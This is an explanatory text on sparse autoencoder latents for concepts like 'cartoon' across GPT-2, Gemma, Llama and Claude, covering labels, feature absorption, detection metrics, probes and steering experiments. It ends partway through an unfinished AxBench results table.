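### Four entries for cartoons and animation

The entries below come from one dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-2 small and three for Google's Gemma 2 models. Density is the number of tokens per million on which a latent fires, however weakly. For the three Gemma dictionaries, which have 16,384 latents each, the table also gives the density of an average latent.

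| Model and layer | Latent | Tokens per million | Average latent in that dictionary | Most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 527 | 460 | not given | "-ishly", "-ists", "-ist", "cartoons" |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 1343 | 9,670 | about 7,570 | "animation", "animated", "Animation", "cartoon" |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 8995 | 1,450 | about 4,760 | "animations", "animation", "anim", "Anim" |
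| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 2716 | 1,250 | about 4,150 | "cartoon", "animated", "Disney", "cartoons" |

Neuronpedia gives the GPT-2 latent two automatic labels, "references to cartoon characters" and "mentions of cartoons". The tokens it promotes fit the second better. They include "-ishly", "-ists" and "-ist", which are endings that can follow "cartoon", so the latent seems to be active on the word itself and to help predict how it continues. "Frog" is also in the top ten, possibly because of Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character often in the news in the years before GPT-2.

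The layer-4 latent in Gemma 2 2B looks broader. Neuronpedia labels it "references to cartoons and animated media, especially regarding their content and creators", and its promoted words include "animator" as well as "cartoon". None of its top ten promoted words is an ending for "cartoon". This suggests that the latent represents a subject rather than a word, but promoted words show only what a latent makes the model more likely to output, which can differ from what activates it.

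The Gemma latent has a density of 0.967% and the GPT-2 latent 0.046%, so the Gemma latent fires about 21 times as often. This ratio doesn't measure the relative breadth of the two models' concepts of a cartoon, because the GPT-2 figure comes from a collection of web pages and the Gemma figure from the Pile, which also contains scientific papers and computer code. The two models also split text into tokens differently, and the latents come from layers at very different depths. The GPT-2 dictionary has 24,576 latents and was built with plain ReLU, while the Gemma dictionary uses JumpReLU.

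The Gemma latent's density is only about 1.3 times the average for its dictionary, but that is still high for a subject like cartoons. Even if one token in 1,000 of the Pile concerned cartoons and the latent fired on all of them, they would account for only about a tenth of its firings. Many of the other firings may be very weak. The latent's activity is therefore poor evidence that a text is about cartoons, unless the latent fires strongly.

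A comparison between layers 4 and 16 of Gemma 2 2B is fairer, because the model, the text and the number of latents are the same. Latent 8995 at layer 16 fires about one-seventh as often as latent 1343 at layer 4. The average number of active latents also drops, but only from 124 to 78, so this setting explains little of the difference. Neuronpedia gives the layer-16 latent three labels, all about animation, and its ten most promoted tokens are all forms of "anim-", with no "cartoon" among them. The same dictionary has a separate latent for comic books, according to Neuronpedia. It is hard to guess from the labels which latent, if either, would fire on a newspaper cartoon.

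For the latent in Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia shows labels from four language models. GPT-4o mini's label is animation and children's entertainment. Claude 3.5 Haiku's covers books, media and entertainment, especially for children, but doesn't mention cartoons or animation. GPT-5's includes studios, cartoons, picture books and proper names, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's covers children's books, picture books, cartoons and animated media. Anyone measuring this latent's selectivity would have to choose one of these labels. For example, firing on a picture book about a bear is correct under Claude Sonnet 4.5's label but would be a false positive for "cartoon".

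The mixture resembles the "children's cartoons" latent that a sparsity penalty can create from two separate directions. Its promoted tokens include "children", "Disney" and the first part of the Russian word for an animated film. The labels and promoted words can't show whether Gemma 2 9B itself groups these things together or the dictionary joined them. A dictionary for the same layer with eight times as many latents has a Neuronpedia entry for comics and comic strips.

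### One latent among a hundred

A dictionary probably uses many latents to describe the token "cartoon", even if it has a single latent for the concept. In Gemma 2 2B's layer-4 dictionary, about 124 latents are active on an average token. If "cartoon" is typical and latent 1343 fires on it, about 123 others do too. They might include latents for nouns, newspapers or the start of a sentence, and the decoder needs all of them to rebuild the activation.

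The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod works through a small case of this kind. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, takes the word "growing" from the third sentence of *Moby Dick*, where the narrator finds himself "growing grim about the mouth". He uses the 4,096-latent dictionary that Bricken and colleagues made for their one-layer model. Only four latents are active enough to register at two decimal places:

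| Latent | Strength, as a percentage of its maximum | What it responds to, according to the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 347 | 45 | "grow" and "grown" |
| 3962 | 15 | words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" |
| 3139 | 12 | words ending in "-ing" |
| 3663 | 8 | verbs to do with the human body |

The automatic label for latent 3663 described physical actions and states involving force or effort, which hardly fits "growing grim". Grindrod looked at the passages on which the latent fires most strongly and found phrases such as "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared". The latent seems to fire on verbs that take a body part, which in Melville's sentence is the mouth, so it made sense in context and its label was wrong.

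Grindrod uses the case to test what he calls the feature composition view, on which a word's meaning in a language model is built up from its active features. "King" would combine features for masculine, royal and leader. A natural argument for this view is that the latents must be parts of each activation, because the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding them together. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable between words. One could rebuild all the words from a stock of columns, but studying the columns would teach us only about printing, not about what the words mean.

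He also doubts that latents look like basic parts of meaning. In the *Moby Dick* example, the "grow" latent supplies nearly all of the core meaning of "growing", and the others add grammar and context. Its label is almost the word itself, so it does little to break the word into simpler ideas. The same would be true of "cartoon" if its main latent were a "cartoon" latent. A random sample of 25 labels from Gemma 2 2B did not look like building blocks either. It included roofing materials, air conditioning systems and video compression standards.

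Grindrod concludes that latents are better treated as units of meaning on a par with words. On this holistic view, a unit's meaning depends on how close it is to other units, so a "cartoon" latent would get its meaning from its distance to latents for comics, animation and so on. One difficulty is that another direction lies between any two latents, and if every direction counted as a feature, there would be infinitely many features. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect anything meaningful halfway between salt and air conditioning. This is convincing for that pair, but less so for closely related concepts such as comic strips and animated films, because it is easy to think of things in between.

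His evidence is limited. "Growing" is a single token from a one-layer model, and he chose it because so few latents were active. His sample of 25 relies on automatic labels, one of which he had just found inaccurate. But the example is useful even without the philosophical conclusion, because even in this unusually clean case, the latent named after the word was one of four that described it, and the other three carried information about how the sentence used it.

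### Comics, anime and caricature in newer dictionaries

Gemma 2 was released in 2024, five years after GPT-2. Its largest model, with 27 billion parameters, has a dictionary of about 131,000 latents at layer 34, and two of them are candidates for a "cartoon" feature. One fires on 130 tokens per million. Neuronpedia labels it "cartoon characters" and includes another language model's description of it as firing strongly on the word "cartoon". The other is for comic strips and fires on 390 tokens per million.

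According to Neuronpedia, one unit of the comic-strip latent raises the score of "cartoon" by 1.41, while one unit of the "cartoon" latent raises it by only 1.09. A researcher who searched by label would therefore pick a different latent from one who searched by promoted word. Each latent's effect in practice also depends on how strongly it fires.

Llama 3.1 8B, also from 2024, has a similar division. At layer 6, Neuronpedia labels one latent "references to cartoons and cartoon-related content" and gives another a label about animated television shows and films. The tokens that the "cartoon" latent promotes most, such as "axies" and "Syntax", have no obvious link to cartoons, which is not surprising so early in the model. In a larger dictionary at layer 15, Neuronpedia labels a latent "comic creation and drawing techniques", which is the closest of all these labels to cartoon as a way of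 drawing.

The examples from models released in 2025 are narrower or harder to interpret. A latent at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B fires on 30 tokens per million, and Neuronpedia labels it "Muppets, Sesame Place, Scooby Doo". It promotes the word "cartoon" most, but "darling", "lavish" and "policeman" are also in the top ten. The Muppets are puppets, so if the label is right, the latent covers something closer to children's characters than cartoons. These densities come from conversations with chatbots, which is another reason not to compare them with those for Gemma 2.

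Neuronpedia labels one latent in Gemma 3 4B "anime titles". The words it promotes include "smiling", "smiled" and the Spanish for "smile". Another latent, in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, is labelled "Anime, manga, light novels" and fires on 40 tokens per million. Neuronpedia gives no score for how well that label predicts the latent's activity.

Another Gemma 3 27B latent, labelled as being about character depth and emotional complexity in anime, is probably mislabelled. Neuronpedia gives its density as 1.304%, or about one token in 77, and ordinary chatbot conversation is very unlikely to concern the emotional depth of anime characters that often. The words it promotes also include "advantages" and "nutshell", which have no obvious connection to anime. The labelling model was probably given a few examples that happened to be about anime and described their subject instead of what the latent was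 responding to.

"Caricature" also has an entry, for the older Gemma 2 2B. It comes from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder and predicts what layers add to the residual stream. Neuronpedia lists it at the first layer, where it fires on 200 tokens per million and promotes nothing recognisably related to caricature. There seems to be no published account of a "cartoon" latent for the newest models with public dictionaries, such as Gemma 4.

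No study appears to have put a "cartoon" latent, in any model, through all five tests of selectivity, coverage, sufficiency, necessity and stability. Li and colleagues describe a similar case involving superheroes. A user of their tool found a latent at layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B whose label described superhero characters and their stories, and it fired on names such as Superman and Batman. Three other latents fired on the same names. One of them responded most strongly to passages with nothing obvious in common. Another concerned heroic films, and when the user tried more names, it fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or on Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that the first latent was for heroes in general and this one was for characters from entertainment franchises. That conclusion rests on a handful of names, but testing Hercules and Sun Wukong did show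 a difference between the two latents that Superman and Batman had not shown.

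## Whether a latent fires on its concept and on nothing else

Trying superhero latents on Hercules and Sun Wukong is an informal detection test. A few names give little idea of how often a latent fires on texts that aren't about the concept or misses texts that are. For a formal test, researchers need a larger set of texts that people or a program have already labeled as about the concept or not.

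### Precision and recall

Precision measures selectivity, and recall measures coverage:

precision = firings on the concept ÷ all firings

recall = firings on the concept ÷ all instances of the concept

Suppose a latent fires on 60 of 100 passages about cartoons and 15 of 900 passages about other subjects. Its recall is 60/100, or 0.60, and its precision is 60/75, or 0.80. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The F1 score is 0.69 here, and it would be low if either precision or recall were low.

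This precision holds only for this mix of passages. If cartoons made up one passage in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the base-rate effect described earlier would cut precision to about 0.03 and leave recall at 0.60. The researcher also has to decide what counts as firing on a passage, since a latent has a separate value for every token. Researchers often use the highest value in the passage, but then a mistaken firing on one token counts as firing on the whole passage. A latent that fires by mistake on one token in 1,000 would count as firing on nearly a tenth of 100-token passages.

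Both measures change with the strength a researcher requires before counting a latent as active. The table continues the invented example:

| What counts as firing | Cartoon passages (of 100) | Other passages (of 900) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value above 5 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Value above 2 | 45 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Any value above zero | 60 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Encoder score slightly below the latent's threshold | 80 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

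The last row uses the encoder's score before the autoencoder sets weak values to zero.

A researcher who reads the 20 strongest passages sees only the first row, where every passage is about cartoons. The 15 mistaken firings come further down the list. The 40 cartoon passages on which the latent doesn't fire aren't in the list, so finding them requires cartoon passages from another source. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, point out that most work on latents relies on the strongest examples, and that some of the more rigorous studies measure only precision. Strong examples can also mislead about selectivity, and Shi and colleagues warn that they can support confident descriptions even of random directions.

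### The Arabic-script test

Nobody can sort millions of tokens by hand, so Bricken and colleagues chose concepts that a program can recognise. For their Arabic-script latent, the program scored each token by

score = log(P(token | Arabic script) ÷ P(token))

The score compares how likely the token is in Arabic-script text with how likely it is in the training text as a whole. A positive score means the token is probably Arabic. The program can estimate the score because Arabic characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters.

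The latent's precision, the share of its firings that fall on Arabic script, is the 81% given earlier. Most of its mistaken firings are weak. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each firing by its strength, Arabic text accounted for most of the total. They cared more about the strong firings because, in a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the predictions is roughly proportional to how strongly it fires.

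The correlation between the Arabic latent's strength and the program's output was 0.74 over about 40 million tokens. Mistaken firings and missed instances both lower this number. The invented cartoon latent, counted only as on or off, has a correlation of 0.66 with its labels. A correlation of 0.74 is therefore compatible with many missed tokens, although uneven firing strength on Arabic text also lowers it.

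Besides the prefix "al-", the latent misses the first token of many characters that the model splits into two. It fires only on the second token, while a different latent fires on the first. Bricken and colleagues put more effort into showing selectivity than coverage, because a latent that fires only in one rare context can't be polysemantic in the usual way.

The test can also be at fault, as it was for another of their latents, one for DNA sequences. The program looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G that were at least two tokens long, because "CAT" on its own could be an ordinary word. It missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or missing bases, and the latent fired on some of these. A simple count would treat those firings as mistakes. Labels for "cartoon" depend on someone's judgement, so a poor score there may likewise be due to the labels as much as the latent.

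### A latent that stays silent on "short"

The first letter of a word is as exact a concept as a script, and every word has one. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a short list of words with their first letters, followed by a word whose first letter the model had to supply, and saved the residual-stream activation at that last word. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. Then they searched every Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionary with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. For most letters, one or two latents were clearly closer than the others.

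These latents did not match the probes in any dictionary. Their errors depended on how many latents could be active at once. The first-letter latents were precise but missed many words when few could be active, and caught most words but also fired on many others when the limit was high. The average F1 score was best at about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best number varied by letter, and for rare letters such as "z" it was the lowest available.

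One case explains some of the missing recall. At layer 3, latent 6510 in a dictionary of about 16,000 looks like a detector for words that begin with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short". The model can still give the first letter of "short", and the probe reads it correctly from the activation. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fires instead.

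Latent 1085 carries the information about the letter. The cosine similarity between its direction and the "starts with S" probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent fires on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation. To test whether this affects the model's output, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the others. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they took the probe's direction out of latent 1085 and removed only the remainder, the effect disappeared.

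Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. A specific latent takes over a general latent's direction, and the general latent does not fire where the specific one does. Someone who had read only the top examples for latent 6510 would have had no reason to suspect an exception.

### Why sparsity rewards the gap

Garfield, the comic-strip cat, can take the place of "short" in an example about cartoons. Suppose a model has one direction for cartoons in general and a perpendicular one for Garfield. Both have length 1, and each has strength 1 when present. A text about Garfield contains both directions, while a text about another cartoon contains only the cartoon direction.

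A dictionary could have one latent for the cartoon direction and another for the Garfield direction. Both would fire at strength 1 on a Garfield text, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. Alternatively, the Garfield latent's decoder direction could point halfway between the two, as in the "children's cartoons" example. That latent alone would then rebuild the Garfield activation, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty on texts about other cartoons is λ with either dictionary. The second dictionary therefore has a lower penalty overall and is just as accurate, provided that the cartoon latent doesn't fire on Garfield texts. Training can achieve this by subtracting the Garfield direction from the cartoon latent's encoder weights, so that the latent scores 1 on other cartoons and 1 − 1 = 0 on Garfield.

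In the "children's cartoons" example, the two concepts always occurred together, so one latent replaced both. Here cartoons often come up without Garfield, and the dictionary keeps its cartoon latent. The latent's decoder direction is exactly right, and it fires only on cartoons, so its precision is 1, but its recall is lower.

Absorption can also be partial. If the Garfield latent takes over a share δ of the cartoon direction, the penalty on a Garfield text is

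λ(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

The penalty is 2λ with no absorption, 1.62λ at one half and 1.41λ at full absorption. It falls steadily as absorption increases, so it favors full absorption over partial absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for decoder directions of any length, where the penalty on the merged latent is only λ. A penalty on the number of active latents would also fall from 2λ to λ.

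They also trained small autoencoders on invented data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the latent for the general feature did not fire whenever the specific feature was present. The same thing happened with BatchTopK, even though it has no L1 penalty, because using one latent instead of two for these features lets another latent fire and improve the reconstruction.

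Real concepts are rarely nested this neatly. "Garfield" is also the name of an American president, so it sometimes occurs without any cartoon. Chanin and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the specific feature occurred on its own 5% of the time. The general latent fired at about 0.67 when both features were present and at 1.00 when only the general one was. A cartoon latent that behaved this way would count as active on Garfield under a threshold of zero and inactive under a threshold of 0.7.

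If cartoon latents behave this way, their recall will be worst on the best-known characters, because a character needs to be fairly common in the training text to get its own latent. In the invented test, the 40 missed passages might be the ones about Garfield and Mickey Mouse. The measured recall would then depend heavily on how many famous characters the researcher included.

### How common absorption is

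To measure absorption across many dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues first identified the main latent for each letter. They added other latents if this raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, since some dictionaries have separate latents for capital "L" and small "l". Then they took the words on which none of these latents fired but the probe was right, and estimated the effect of removing each active latent. A word counted as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and that latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe got right.

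By this measure, the average rate reaches about 0.35, or roughly one word in three, in some dictionaries, according to Shi and colleagues. It rises as dictionaries become larger and sparser. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in dictionaries they trained themselves for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

Shi and colleagues have several objections to these rates. Chanin and colleagues chose all three thresholds by hand and did not estimate how often the method reports absorption where there is none. The tests on real models cover only spelling, and they stop at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because by about layer 18 the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing latents at the original word has little effect. The proof compares a particular family of dictionaries, so it does not show that the best possible dictionary would absorb.

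Chanin and colleagues say that each threshold lies near the middle of a range that gives similar results. For example, the threshold for the gap between the two largest effects could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0. They also think their rates are probably too low, because the method leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorption or the main latent still fires weakly. It is hard to know whether false positives offset these missed cases, because there is no estimate of how common they are. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the evidence that absorption occurs is much stronger, because the intervention for "short" showed where the information had gone.

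Using probes as the standard is a deeper problem. A probe's direction comes from labels that people supplied, and Shi and colleagues note that the absorption rate compares latents with this direction and not with the model's own units. A model might store the first letter of "short" as a fact about that word, without using a general "starts with S" feature. The main latent's failure to fire on "short" would then accurately reflect the model. The experiment on latent 1085 counts against this reading for "short", since only the part of the latent that lay along the general probe's direction affected the answer. The question is still open for "cartoon", because a model could represent Garfield as a lazy cat in a comic strip without using whatever direction it has for cartoons in general.

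### Linear probes and differences of means

A researcher with labelled passages does not need a dictionary to detect cartoons. A linear probe computes a score from the activation x,

score = w·x + b

and training adjusts the direction w and the offset b until the score separates the cartoon passages from the others as well as possible. An even simpler method requires no training beyond taking two averages:

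d = average activation on cartoon passages − average activation on other passages

Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the average activation is (3, 1, 2) for cartoon passages and (1, 1, 1) for other passages. The difference-of-means direction d is then (2, 0, 1). To score an activation, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in d and add the results. The cartoon average scores 8 and the other average scores 3, so a natural threshold is 5.5, halfway between them. A new passage with activation (2.5, 4, 1) scores 6 and counts as a cartoon passage. Its large second number doesn't affect the score, because both averages have the same second number.

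The method fails if the two sets of passages have the same average activation and differ only in how their activations spread around it. It also picks up any other difference between the sets. If all the cartoon passages are television reviews and none of the others are, d will point partly towards reviews.

Chess allows an unusually clear comparison of probes and latents because the board position determines which labels are correct. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose study Shi and colleagues review, trained dictionaries on a model that had learned to predict chess moves. On a score for how well single latents detect properties of the board, the best dictionaries reached 0.48 and linear probes reached 0.98. A second score used every latent that detected a property with a precision of at least 0.95 on the training games, and counted the property as present if any of them fired. On this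 score, the best dictionaries reached 0.85 and the probes again reached 0.98. The two scores measure different things, but we would expect the dictionaries to do this much better on the second if several precise latents each covered part of a property.

For ordinary text, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) studied four conditions in which dictionaries might be expected to have an advantage: few labelled examples, very few positives among the examples, some wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts. In these conditions an ordinary probe can easily fit accidents of the data, whereas a probe that can only choose among ready-made latents has less freedom to do so. But according to Shi and colleagues, probes built on latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in all four conditions, though they did better on some individual datasets. Adding latents to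 a set of other methods did not reliably help either. Wu and colleagues (2025) also found dictionaries uncompetitive at detecting concepts in their benchmark, AxBench.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which built Gemma Scope, reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes did better than probes built on latents, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 that December.

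A good detection score for a latent may be weak evidence that the dictionary has found the model's own directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), also covered in Shi and colleagues' review, trained dictionaries with the encoder or the decoder frozen at its random starting values, or with the decoder directions kept close to them. With one latent per concept, these dictionaries scored 0.69 on concept detection, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The gap was somewhat larger when a probe could use five latents. These were not random detectors, because the rest of each dictionary still learned from real activations. But with tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some latent will often match a given concept fairly well by chance.

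Similarly, a probe can score well on a property that the model has never learned to use. Probes on an untrained chess model scored 0.89 at telling whether a player could still castle, because the ability to castle correlates with the move number and with how the transcript is written. The labels also define in advance what the probe is trained to detect, so a good "cartoon" probe does not show that the model groups comic strips and animated films together.

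### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Defenders of dictionaries reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. Training a probe requires someone to have thought of the concept and collected examples of it, whereas a dictionary, like a clustering algorithm, produces thousands of candidates before anyone knows what to look for. Researchers can then collect labels for an interesting candidate and train a probe.

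Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether latents can be used to find differences between collections of text. They ran the texts through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of about 65,000 latents fired anywhere in each text, and ranked the latents by how much more often they fired in one collection than in another. On film descriptions sorted by genre, the top latent for action films concerned action plots and confrontations, but the top latent for musicals concerned constructing a creative scenario. When they compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other models, the method suggested that Grok-4 more often clarifies ambiguities in a question. A language model that read the answers also found this, with a difference of about 20 percentage points.

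Jiang and colleagues also hid ten texts with an odd combination of properties, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their dictionary method recovered the hidden combinations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. For comparing collections, the dictionary method also used between an eighth and a half as many tokens as their two language-model baselines. They did not trust the latents' existing labels, so they relabelled the top 200 before using them and had a language model check each proposed difference against the texts.

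A latent with mediocre recall can still be useful for this kind of comparison. The invented cartoon latent, with its recall of 0.60 and 15 false positives in 900 non-cartoon passages, would fire on 7.5% of a collection in which 10% of passages concern cartoons and on about 2.8% of one in which 2% do. This understates the difference but gets its direction right. Absorption could make the comparison misleading. Suppose both collections were 10% cartoons, but all the cartoon passages in one were about Garfield, and the latent was silent on Garfield. It would fire on 7.5% of one collection and 1.5% of the other. Unless the Garfield latent also appeared on the list, a researcher would wrongly conclude that one collection had fewer cartoon passages.

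Dictionaries might also help where suitable labels are hard to get. If every cartoon passage available for labelling is also about children, a probe trained on those passages can't separate the two concepts, but a dictionary trained on a wider range of text might have a latent for each. However, the latent in Gemma 2 9B that promotes "cartoon", "Disney" and "children" suggests that dictionaries don't always keep such concepts separate.

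## What happens when one latent is raised or removed

A latent can fire on every passage about cartoons and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the latent's value as the model runs and check whether the output changes. Raising it on an unrelated prompt tests whether it is sufficient to bring cartoons into the output, and removing it on a text about cartoons tests whether the model needs it to handle the concept.

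### Adding and clamping

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction d to the activation x:

x′ = x + αd

The number α sets the strength, and the later layers run on x′ instead of x. The formula applies to any direction, including one from a linear probe or a difference of means.

Clamping instead sets the latent to a chosen value v. The researcher encodes the activation and records the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, which is the part that the dictionary misses. They then change the latent's value from f to v, decode, and add e back. The other latents keep their values, so the result simplifies to

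x′ = x + (v − f)d

Clamping a latent is the same as adding its direction with a strength that varies from token to token. Suppose a latent has the value 3 on "cartoon" and 0 on "mayor". Adding 10 units of its direction gives 13 on "cartoon" and 10 on "mayor". Clamping it to 10 gives 10 on both, which means adding 7 units on "cartoon" and 10 on "mayor". If the researcher left out the reconstruction error e, the model would run on an imperfect reconstruction, and the damage from that would be mixed up with the effect of changing the latent.

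To remove a latent, researchers clamp it to zero, so that x′ = x − fd. This changes nothing on tokens where the latent was already zero. A cartoon latent that doesn't fire on Garfield because of absorption would look unnecessary on a text about Garfield, even though the Garfield latent was supplying the cartoon direction. Researchers can instead remove the whole direction, with x′ = x − (x·d)d when d has length 1, but that also removes whatever other latents contribute along d, so it no longer tests a single latent.

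Researchers also clamp latents to negative values, which no text can produce because the encoder never outputs a negative number. This pushes the model away from the concept, and could do so even on text where the model wasn't using the latent. The effect of a negative clamp is therefore weaker evidence that the model needed the latent than the effect of setting it to zero.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

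The best-known intervention on a latent comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The team trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, using residual stream activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. In the largest dictionary, which had about 34 million latents, they found one whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They studied it closely, along with three others, because its meaning seemed straightforward, but did not claim it was typical.

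No simple program can recognise text about a bridge in the way that one can recognise Arabic script. The researchers therefore asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 of the latent's firings. Templeton and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3:

| Score | How the label relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Only vaguely related, or related to a part of the passage far from the firing |
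| 2 | Loosely related to the token that fired, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the text that fired |

The strong firings matched the label very well. Some weaker ones were on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. These ratings cover only text on which the latent fired, so they measure only selectivity.

Coverage was harder to measure because the researchers had no unbiased way to generate texts about the bridge. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article through the model in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The latent had the highest average activation of any in every version. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. The researchers chose the pictures by hand, so this result doesn't show how reliably the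 latent responds to images.

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest value in the dictionary's training data, on every token, made Claude begin to identify itself as the bridge. In a milder example, clamping a latent for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum changed Claude's answer about the best way to get to a grocery store down the street from walking to walking across a bridge.

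This is good evidence for the labels. The researchers inferred them from the texts on which the latents fired, and the effects on unrelated prompts agreed with them. But the output is strange for a latent that represents the bridge, because people who write about the bridge don't usually claim to be it. The clamp was active on every token, including those where the model was describing itself, which may be why the model merged the two subjects.

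Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to push latents beyond their normal range to get interesting results, but extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, typically produced nonsense. They suspected that large values were necessary because a latent normally fires together with several related ones, and they were raising only one. If so, the model normally represents the bridge with a group of latents, and clamping one of them to a large value compensates for not raising the others.

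They also compared latents with difference-of-means directions built from one or two examples on each side. In seven cases where steering with a latent worked, steering with the difference of means worked about as well in two and was not useful in five. This comparison favours latents, because the researchers chose cases where latents had already worked, and a difference of means from so few examples is very noisy. They acknowledged that other methods might do as well or better with more data.

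### Coffee, tennis and coffins in Llama 3.1

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the bridge experiment exactly. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, January 2026) reports similar experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using a published dictionary of about 33,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers.

The replication reproduced the basic results. A latent at layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, although it missed "ristretto" and "crema". Among sentences written to match the four levels of Anthropic's scale, it fired more strongly on the more relevant ones. Llama normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it completed the sentence with coffee when the latent was raised with a coefficient of 2. This coefficient multiplies the latent's direction,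 so it is not comparable with Anthropic's multiples of a latent's maximum activation.

Steering worked best in the middle layers of the network. Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic output, and steering late layers had little effect. Ronge and colleagues describe this as a qualitative impression because they did not have the resources to measure it thoroughly.

Strength mattered too, and sometimes in odd ways. With the prompt "My favorite sport is", they raised the only latent for tennis at layer 16:

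| Coefficient | Llama's favourite sport |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseball |
| 1 | Soccer, with a mention of basketball |
| 2 | Tennis, followed by several other sports |

Raising another latent, for the effects of coffee on health, made the model name coffee at a coefficient of 5. At 6 and 8, the model chose hot tea first and mentioned coffee only afterwards, and at 8 its syntax began to break down. A latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, but never to a pigeon, even with stronger steering.

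The researchers used one random seed and sampled the model's words partly at random. A small change to the activation can flip a close choice between baseball and soccer, even if the change has nothing to do with tennis. To show that the tennis latent caused the soccer answer, they would need many samples and a comparison with random directions of the same length. The evidence for the sadness latent is clearer, because at a coefficient of 10 it turned cheerful openings into sorrowful stories on more than one prompt.

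Some latents also responded to context or spelling instead of the concept in their label. A latent labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. A latent at layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", so it also fired on "coffin".

Even accurate labels did not single out one latent. Layer 18 had five coffee latents, and the 32 layers together had more than 150 with "coffee" in their labels. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each of the five labels at layer 18. The intended latent responded most strongly in only two of the five groups. Three latents at different layers shared the label "references to coffee", but they fired on different words and had different effects when the researchers raised them. Showing that one of these latents can steer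 the model towards coffee is therefore no reason to call it the model's coffee feature.

### AxBench

A few vivid examples can't show how well latents usually steer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, testing 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and two in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it.

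A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The detection test used new passages, some deliberately difficult. If the concept were "cartoon" as a drawing style, for example, a difficult passage might use a related word in an unrelated sense. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

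For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept while it followed an ordinary instruction. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A response that kept mentioning cartoons but ignored the question would therefore score zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

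| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
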